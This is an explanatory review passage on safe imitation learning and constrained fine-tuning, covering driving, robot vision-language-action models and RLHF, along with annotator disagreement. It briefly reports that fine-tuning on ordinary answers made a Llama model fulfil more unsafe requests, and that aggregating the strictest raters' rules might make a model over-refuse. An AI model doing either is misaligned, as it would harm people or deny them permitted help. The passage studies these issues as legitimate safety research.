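Let $\varepsilon$ measure the difference between the imitator's and the expert's state-action frequencies after training, $T$ the number of steps, and $c_{\max}$ the largest imitation cost per step. If training includes the layer, the extra imitation cost is at most $2\varepsilon T c_{\max}$. If the designer adds the layer later, the extra cost can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ until it reaches the order of $Tc_{\max}$. Before that limit, making a trip ten times as long can multiply the extra cost by 100, compared with ten when training includes the layer.

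The comparison assumes that the expert always acts safely and that training reaches the same $\varepsilon$ either way. The second assumption may favour FAGIL, since Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that the layer can make adversarial training less stable.

They tested the methods on about 1,500 car trajectories that drones recorded over a straight stretch of highway. One simulated car followed the learned policy while the others replayed their recordings. The first number in each cell is for a network that outputs a bell curve over actions, and the second is for a normalizing flow, which can represent more complicated distributions. The last column is the average distance between the simulated car and the real one over four seconds.

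| Method | Crashed or left the road | Average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 13% / 11% | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| GAIL with a safety penalty (RAIL) | 22% / 11% | 0.48 / 0.53 |
| GAIL with the layer added afterwards | 0% / 0% | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| FAGIL, checking centres | 0% / 0% | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| FAGIL, checking corners | 0% / 0% | 0.59 / 0.58 |

The layer prevented the crashes whether or not training included it, but it made imitation less accurate. Training with it helped only slightly, although four seconds may be too short for the quadratic growth to show. The safety penalty did not reduce crashes here, although it did in the Los Angeles tests described earlier. Geiger and Straehle suspect that their small dataset was part of the reason.

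The study used many human drivers as experts and had an explicit safety constraint, but it pooled their demonstrations and did not measure how much the drivers disagreed. It also removed starting states that were already unsafe and ignored any vehicle behind the simulated car, on the grounds that the driver behind is to blame for a rear-end collision. An emergency stop that caused a pile-up would therefore have counted as safe. But if those vehicles were included and their drivers could do anything, most starting states would have no safe action.

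A policy trained with a layer should also keep it, or it may crash as the drone described earlier did without its filter.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does the same job without simulating future manoeuvres at every step. It is a function $h(s)$ that scores how safe a state is. Yang and colleagues list three requirements, which in their simplest form are:

- $h(s)\ge 0$ in every starting state.
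- $h(s)<0$ in every dangerous state.
- Whenever $h(s)\ge 0$, the next state $s'$ satisfies $\dfrac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}\ge -k\,h(s)$, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $k$ is a positive constant.

Suppose $h$ is the car's spare distance in metres beyond its stopping distance, $k$ is 1 per second and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. With 10 metres to spare, the car may use up at most 1 metre in the next step. If it does, it may use up at most 0.9 metres in the step after, then 0.81. The spare distance can approach zero but never fall below it. A safety layer enforces this by choosing, from the actions that satisfy the third requirement, the one closest to the proposed action. The designer has to find a function $h$ for which at least one action always satisfies that requirement.

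If $h$ is learned from data, it can be wrong in unfamiliar states, just as the policy can. Yang and colleagues could not ask people to demonstrate crashes, so they trained $h$ to be negative on 1,024 computer-generated states close to obstacles and positive on the demonstrated states. This training does not ensure that $h$ has the right sign in states unlike either group. They used $h$ only as a penalty during training, which left many collisions. They suggest a run-time shield as future work. Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid in 2026 and found that it was unsafe in about one episode in 2,000, even with a learned filter switched on.

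### When to hand back control

A safety layer can only prevent dangers its designer has modelled. A person may recognise other dangers, but the policy must first detect that it needs help.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several networks on the same demonstrations. The learner may act only if it passes two tests:

1. **Discrepancy.** The squared difference between the networks' average action and the expert's action is at most $\tau$.
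2. **Doubt.** The variance of the networks' actions is at most $\chi$.

The car takes the learner's action only if the average of its networks' proposals is close enough to the expert's action (threshold $\tau$) and their variance is low enough (threshold $\chi$). Otherwise, it takes the expert's action. Suppose $\tau=0.2$, $\chi=0.02$ and the expert would accelerate at 1.0. In a familiar state, five networks propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The average matches the expert and the variance is 0.004, so the learner acts. In an unfamiliar state, they propose 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8. The average still matches, but only by luck, and the variance is 0.29, so the expert acts.

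Menda and colleagues found that, with the discrepancy test alone, a learner balancing a simulated pendulum could act in scattered, often dangerous states where it agreed with the expert by chance. The doubt test kept it close to familiar states. On a simulated running robot, the doubt test also produced a better learner for the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert. The robot task had no definition of safety, so the joint score served as a proxy for it. Combining the tests was more cautious than using either alone. Each task had only one expert, a program, so the experiments involved no disagreement between experts.

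The doubt test treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. This is reasonable if experts keep well away from danger, but on a narrow mountain road every expert drives close to the edge, so familiar states can be dangerous too. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem but offer no method for choosing the thresholds.

Handing over also takes time. If a driver needs three seconds to take control, a car at 30 m/s travels 90 metres first, and without a safety layer it could easily crash in that time. Frequent short interruptions are inconvenient too. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a variant by Hoque and colleagues that starts querying the expert when the estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. The expert gives more answers in total, but in fewer sessions.

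### An imitator that asks when its models differ

Cohen and colleagues' imitator has a mathematical guarantee for an environment that never restarts, so the learner cannot start over after a mistake such as crashing a car. The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.

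For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking the demonstrator to act. With two leading models and two actions, it works like this:

| Model A: brake / continue | Model B: brake / continue | Imitator brakes | Imitator continues | Imitator asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
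| 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Taking the minimum keeps the imitator from doing things the demonstrator would not do. If the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including the times it asks, an action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. These factors can multiply over many steps, so the overall guarantee is weaker.

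Let $w_0$ be the prior probability of the true model and $|A|$ the number of actions. The true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w_0$. The expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

$$B=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w_0}+12\right),$$

so questions become rarer, although they may never stop. Now take a bad event that would happen within $t$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator acted throughout. With $X=t^2B$, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays among the leading ones is at most

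$$\frac{X}{\left(\ln\frac{X}{27p}-3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\left(\frac{X}{27p}\right)^{1/3}\right)\right)^3}.$$

This bound falls to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, $w_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.001$ and 100 steps, it drops below 1 only if $p$ is smaller than about $10^{-74{,}000}$. So for most practical purposes, the guarantee covers only things the demonstrator would never do. There is also a 1% chance that the true model drops out, in which case the guarantee fails. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require a smaller $\alpha$, which would multiply $B$ by $10^{12}$.

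The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The true demonstrator must be on the list of models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The designer must choose $\alpha$ well below $w_0$ without knowing $w_0$. The environment must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

The method did much better than its bound in a toy simulation of a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The list contained about half a million models. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the expected number of client requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The test had one simulated demonstrator and no explicit safety constraint.

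### How many questions would it need?

The forum post that announced the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, drew an objection about models that imitate a person correctly until one crucial decision. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely models, one of which is correct, and each of the others makes its only mistake at a different decision. At each of those 999 decisions, one model's prediction differs from the rest, so the imitator has to ask 999 times. The number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w_0$, and $w_0$ could be astronomically small for a detailed model of a human.

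One of the paper's authors agreed that the worst case is at least this bad and that the proven bound is worse. But he considered the example unrealistic, since most wrong models would also fail at ordinary predictions. If each answer eliminates half of the wrong models, about ten answers are enough to rule out nearly all of 1,000. The only wrong models left would be those that are rarely wrong, and the number of further questions would depend on how probable those models are compared with the correct one.

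Another commenter proposed a way to reduce the number of questions the imitator asks. It assumes that the harmful models have a total prior probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the true model has at least $\delta$. The imitator acts without asking if one action leads the other by more than $\varepsilon$, because removing the harmful models would not change which action leads. It also acts without asking if no remaining model supports the other action. For a demonstrator who never acts at random, this takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ questions, or about 15 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, ignoring constants.

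The original critic accepted this for non-random demonstrators but pointed out that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might still be enormous. He also asked whether it is safe to wait for an answer if many systems stop at the same time. For example, a sudden snowstorm could make thousands of cars in a fleet stop and request help at once. The discussion did not settle either point.

### Whom to ask when the experts disagree

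Networks trained with squared error on the two drivers who pass the obstacle at −1 and +1 all learn to steer to 0. Their outputs agree, so the doubt test does not trigger and the car heads for the obstacle. The discrepancy test would stop the car, because each driver's action differs from 0 by 1, but it works only while a driver is present for comparison. Menda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the expert mostly has one way of acting in each state.

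Networks that each predict an average action $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ can separate the two problems. For $M$ networks with an overall average of $\bar\mu$, the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{variation in the demonstrations}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{doubt about the average}} .$$

At the obstacle, the first part is 1 and the second is close to zero. In the unfamiliar state from the earlier example, the second part is 0.29. More demonstrations reduce the second part but not the first. The designer cannot tell from the first part whether two drivers disagree or one driver is inconsistent, and so needs recordings labelled by driver.

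Similarly, the Bayesian imitator does not query the demonstrator when all its leading models assign equal probability to the demonstrator going left or right. If a different driver answers each query, the imitator learns to pick an expert at random at every step and imitate that one, which is dangerous at the obstacle even if the imitation is perfect.

If the policy's only problem is that a state is unfamiliar, it can ask any safe and competent driver for help. If the drivers differ in style, the policy should keep asking the same one until the manoeuvre is over. If they disagree about what is safe, such as whether a 2-metre gap is enough, asking one of them only reveals that driver's opinion, so the designer or a regulator has to set the limit beforehand. Neither Menda and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested a policy that could ask several experts.

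### What 300 clean runs show

Testing does not require a model of traffic or a person on call. If a policy breaks a limit with probability $p$ per run, the chance of no violations in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.00994 .$$

After 300 runs without a violation, a designer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs without a violation, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million such runs.

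The result applies only to the policy that the designer tested. In Cao and Borrelli's 2026 racing study, networks trained in the same way differed widely in safety. If the designer tried several policies and chose one that passed, it may have passed by luck. For example, if ten policies each have a true violation rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a violation is about 40%. The designer should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh runs.

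The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If 15 of the 300 runs were on wet roads, and all 15 finished without a violation, the violation rate on wet roads could still be as high as 18%. If all 300 were on dry roads, the test provides no information about wet ones.

Staging a rare situation is more efficient than waiting for it to occur. Suppose a neighbouring driver drifts alongside at a merge on one trip in 10,000. A designer who stages this 300 times without a collision can put an upper limit of 1% on the collision rate in that situation, so it would cause a collision on at most about one trip in a million. This estimate assumes that the staged drivers behave like real ones and that the designer knows how often the situation occurs. The tests also don't cover situations the designer did not think of.

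Counting violations requires a definition of a violation. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) offers a different kind of bound for cases where nobody has written down the goal. The method uses people's rankings of demonstrations to estimate which reward functions are plausible, then scores a policy under many of them. If the policy scores at least 50 under 95% of the plausible reward functions, 50 is a lower bound on its performance with 95% confidence.

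They tested this method on Atari games, without an explicit safety constraint. The confidence in its bound depends on the prior and on the assumed link between rewards and rankings, so it is not a measured failure rate. The method also assumes that the demonstrator has one true reward function. If one driver values a 5-metre gap and another values getting through the junction quickly, a bound computed from their pooled rankings may not hold for either driver.

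## Do these methods carry over to large models trained on many people's demonstrations?

These methods carry over in part. Several teams have taken a large model first trained by imitation, trained it further under safety constraints, and reduced violations without losing task success. None of them tested this with demonstrators who disagree about what is safe. Language-model researchers have measured such disagreement, but mostly among people who judge answers rather than people who write them.

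### Robot models that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and outputs robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers typically start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations using behaviour cloning. The demonstrations come from people steering robots remotely, simulation or other sources.

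Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained such a model further in simulated homes, where a robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. They use the constrained objective from earlier, but replace the imitation loss with an expected task reward and set a separate budget for each safety cost. Imitation is used only to train the starting policy. The costs cover five hazards, including collisions in tight corners, damage to fragile objects near the target, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation adds 1, and each cost has its own Lagrange multiplier. In the table, the first number is the success rate and the second is the average cost per run.

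| Task | Cloning only | Reward training without a constraint | Reward training with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0% / 13.5 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick one up | 86.0% / 10.3 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 14.0% / 14.0 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

On the longest task, reward training alone made the robot more successful but also three times as dangerous. Adding the constraint cut the safety cost by 84% across the three tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues set the limit for each task at 20% of the unconstrained robot's safety cost. On the first task, that limit is about 2.3, which still allows a violation on every run.

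The adaptive multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit. The training scenes also mattered a lot. Training with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the hazards raised the cost on the first task to 5.0 and lowered success to 64.5%. This fits the racing result, where most of the gain came from the states that training visited.

The study had an explicit safety constraint, but its starting model, SPOC, learned by imitating shortest paths in simulation, so there were no human experts and no disagreement between experts.

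### Collision-free demonstrations and a learned simulator

*SafeDojo* (2026) also found that safe demonstrations were not enough to prevent collisions. It started with a variant of OpenVLA, the model mentioned earlier that was trained on many pooled robot datasets, and used behavior cloning on only collision-free demonstrations of the test tasks. After this training, the robot arm completed 52.1% of tasks, but only 39.0% without hitting an obstacle. In one group of four tasks, nearly half of the successful runs included a collision.

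SafeDojo then trains the policy inside a learned video simulator, so collisions cause no damage. One network scores progress on the task, another predicts the probability of contact, and a multiplier sets their relative weight. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Task success | Success without a collision | Successful runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
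| Cloning collision-free demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| The same model with a run-time filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA's method comes from completing more tasks, since both methods had collisions in the same share of their successes. When obstacles were in places that training had not covered, the two methods practically tied, at 49.6% and 49.5% collision-free success.

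The constraint also applies to a proxy for safety, the average of the 16 highest predicted contact probabilities in a run. On one task, this average ended at 0.10, half the budget of 0.2, yet at least 16% of runs included a collision. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget in the simulator does not show that the real constraint holds.

The multiplier's starting value also had a large effect on that task. Starting at 0.2 gave 58% collision-free success, compared with 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. Training a model this large allowed only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value.

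### Applying the safety cost only near danger

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to weighing reward against cost everywhere. A limit on expected cost still permits occasional serious violations, and the penalty can make a robot timid where there is no danger. They instead train a critic to estimate

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $\ell$ is a safety margin that turns negative when the robot breaks a limit. The critic looks for the worst moment ahead under the best available policy. Because the formula takes a minimum and not a sum, a long safe stretch cannot make up for one collision.

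If the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training updates the policy only to increase the task reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to raise the critic's rating. A multiplier still sets the strength of the second kind of update, but has no effect on the first.

On five simulated tasks, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation averaged 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA's method, but it still ranged from only 32% to 68%. The abstract reports a 57% reduction in cost, but the reductions on the five tasks average 47%.

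A comparison on a wheeled robot helps to separate the two ideas:

| Method | Reached the goal without a violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA's method | 34% | 14.6 |
| New critic, used as an ordinary penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| New critic, used only near danger | 54% | 6.9 |

Most of the reduction in cost seems to come from the critic, and all of the gain in success from restricting where it applies.

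For most of the tasks, another vision-language model, rather than a person, scored each image for hazards such as a nearby obstacle or too little room to manoeuvre. Tayal and Nambi chose by hand how much each hazard counted. On the wheeled robot, for example, touching an obstacle counted five and lack of room three. People with different safety standards would choose different weights.

### Why fine-tuning on written answers is behaviour cloning

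Developers of language models often collect prompts with answers that people wrote, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, this supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$-\sum_i\log p_\theta(y_i|x_i)=-\sum_i\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\,|\,x_i,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

The right-hand side splits each answer into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the writer is the expert. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning often call this behaviour cloning.

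The model outputs a probability for every possible token, so it can copy several writers without averaging them. If 90% of writers refuse a certain kind of dangerous request and 10% answer it, a model that copies them perfectly answers it 10% of the time. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this tendency to cover everything in the data mass-covering. The first few tokens usually determine which group the model copies, much as the first steering movement did at the obstacle.

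Harmless demonstrations can also make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests the longer it trained on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and human-written answers. A likely reason is that ordinary answers rarely include refusals, so the model trains almost entirely on examples of compliance.

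### From demonstrations to judgements

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), imitation can teach a model anything that people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. A person may recognise a harmful medical answer without being able to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability by having people compare answers instead of supplying demonstrations. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

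Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected two separate judgements, one of which answer is more helpful and one of which is more harmful. The first set trains a reward model $r$ and the second a cost model $c$. The cost model learns from pairs with the same formula that OSIL uses for clips of driving. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

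and a Lagrange multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds $d$. The middle term penalises drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. It is all that remains of imitation in the objective.

The budget is weaker than in driving because the learned cost can be negative. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives its range as $-C^{\max}$ to $C^{\max}$. Suppose 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, so the model satisfies a budget of zero even though 10% of its answers are harmful. If costs could not be negative, a zero budget would rule this out.

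Later work disagrees about what to fix:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, the option that did worse in the SafeVLA tests.
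- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* keeps the multiplier but objects to the memory and computation needed to train three models.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

A model can meet any of these limits and still cause a kind of harm that the judges overlooked, as with the driving hazards that nobody marked.

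### Whose judgement of harm?

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. About three people scored each answer on toxicity and four other qualities, using five-point scales. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

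That figure includes any difference between raters, even "agree" against "strongly agree", so it makes disagreement look larger than it is. If three raters each picked one of two neighbouring points at random, they would differ 75% of the time. A better measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues compared. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but men also disagreed among themselves.

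It is unclear how much of this disagreement is explained by demographics. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. Agreement was even lower, at 0.24, and the raters' demographics only weakly predicted their ratings. Grouping people by demographics may therefore miss much of the disagreement.

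The usual practice is to keep only the majority's label. Suppose 20% of possible raters consider an answer harmful because it insults a group they belong to. With three random raters, the majority label is "harmful" about 10% of the time. With 123 raters, it practically never is. Hiring more raters therefore makes it more likely that the minority's objection is lost, even though it may come from the people with the most relevant experience. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier arguments that the majority can be systematically wrong in this situation.

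In Ali and colleagues' tests, models fine-tuned on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority labels. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since a majority vote turns about three ratings into one.

A designer who keeps the ratings must still decide how to use them. If the cost of the insulting answer is the share of people who object, that cost is 0.2, and a budget of 0.25 would allow the model to give the answer every time. The designer could instead give the insulted group half of the total weight, which raises the cost to 0.5. The expert weights from earlier sections apply directly here. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes jury learning, which models every rater and lets the designer choose how much each demographic group counts.

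*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. In its models, a rule can only make an answer count as more unsafe, so adding rules moves the result towards the strictest group. The same thing happened with the two reviewers of taxi trips. A language model trained this way might refuse too many requests.

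The objective in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights $w_k$ on the goals to balance with multipliers $\lambda_j$ on the goals with hard limits. A designer could give each group of raters its own reward model and weight those models instead of goals. None of the constrained fine-tuning studies described here tests whether that would protect a minority's standard of harm. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) also criticises Safe RLHF's data for lacking demographic variety in how it defines safety.

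### There is no nearest safe answer

The racing procedure moved each action to the nearest safe one, and a similar step can be added to a robot model. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, the run-time filter in the SafeDojo comparison. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, depth cameras locate it, and the filter fits an ellipsoid around it. A control barrier function then corrects the proposed movement, as described earlier.

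Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. The proof does not cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle. To remove stray measurements, the system discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, so the ellipsoid could leave out a long handle. The filter improved collision avoidance and task success in Hu and colleagues' own tests with another robot model, but it lowered task success by 20 percentage points in the SafeDojo comparison.

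The projection fails for text because closeness in wording is a poor measure of safety. Changing one digit in a dosage can make a safe answer deadly, while two answers with no words in common can be equally safe. Safety also depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. A designer can measure the gap between two cars, but has to rely on a learned cost model or people's judgement to decide whether an answer is harmful.

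Disagreement between writers is also harder to detect than disagreement between drivers. Many drivers pass the same obstacle, but a fine-tuning set may contain only one answer to each prompt. If one writer refuses a question about sleeping pills and another answers a slightly different one, the difference could come from the writers or from the questions. Developers could tell which by giving the same sensitive prompts to several writers and recording who wrote each answer, as rating studies do with judges.
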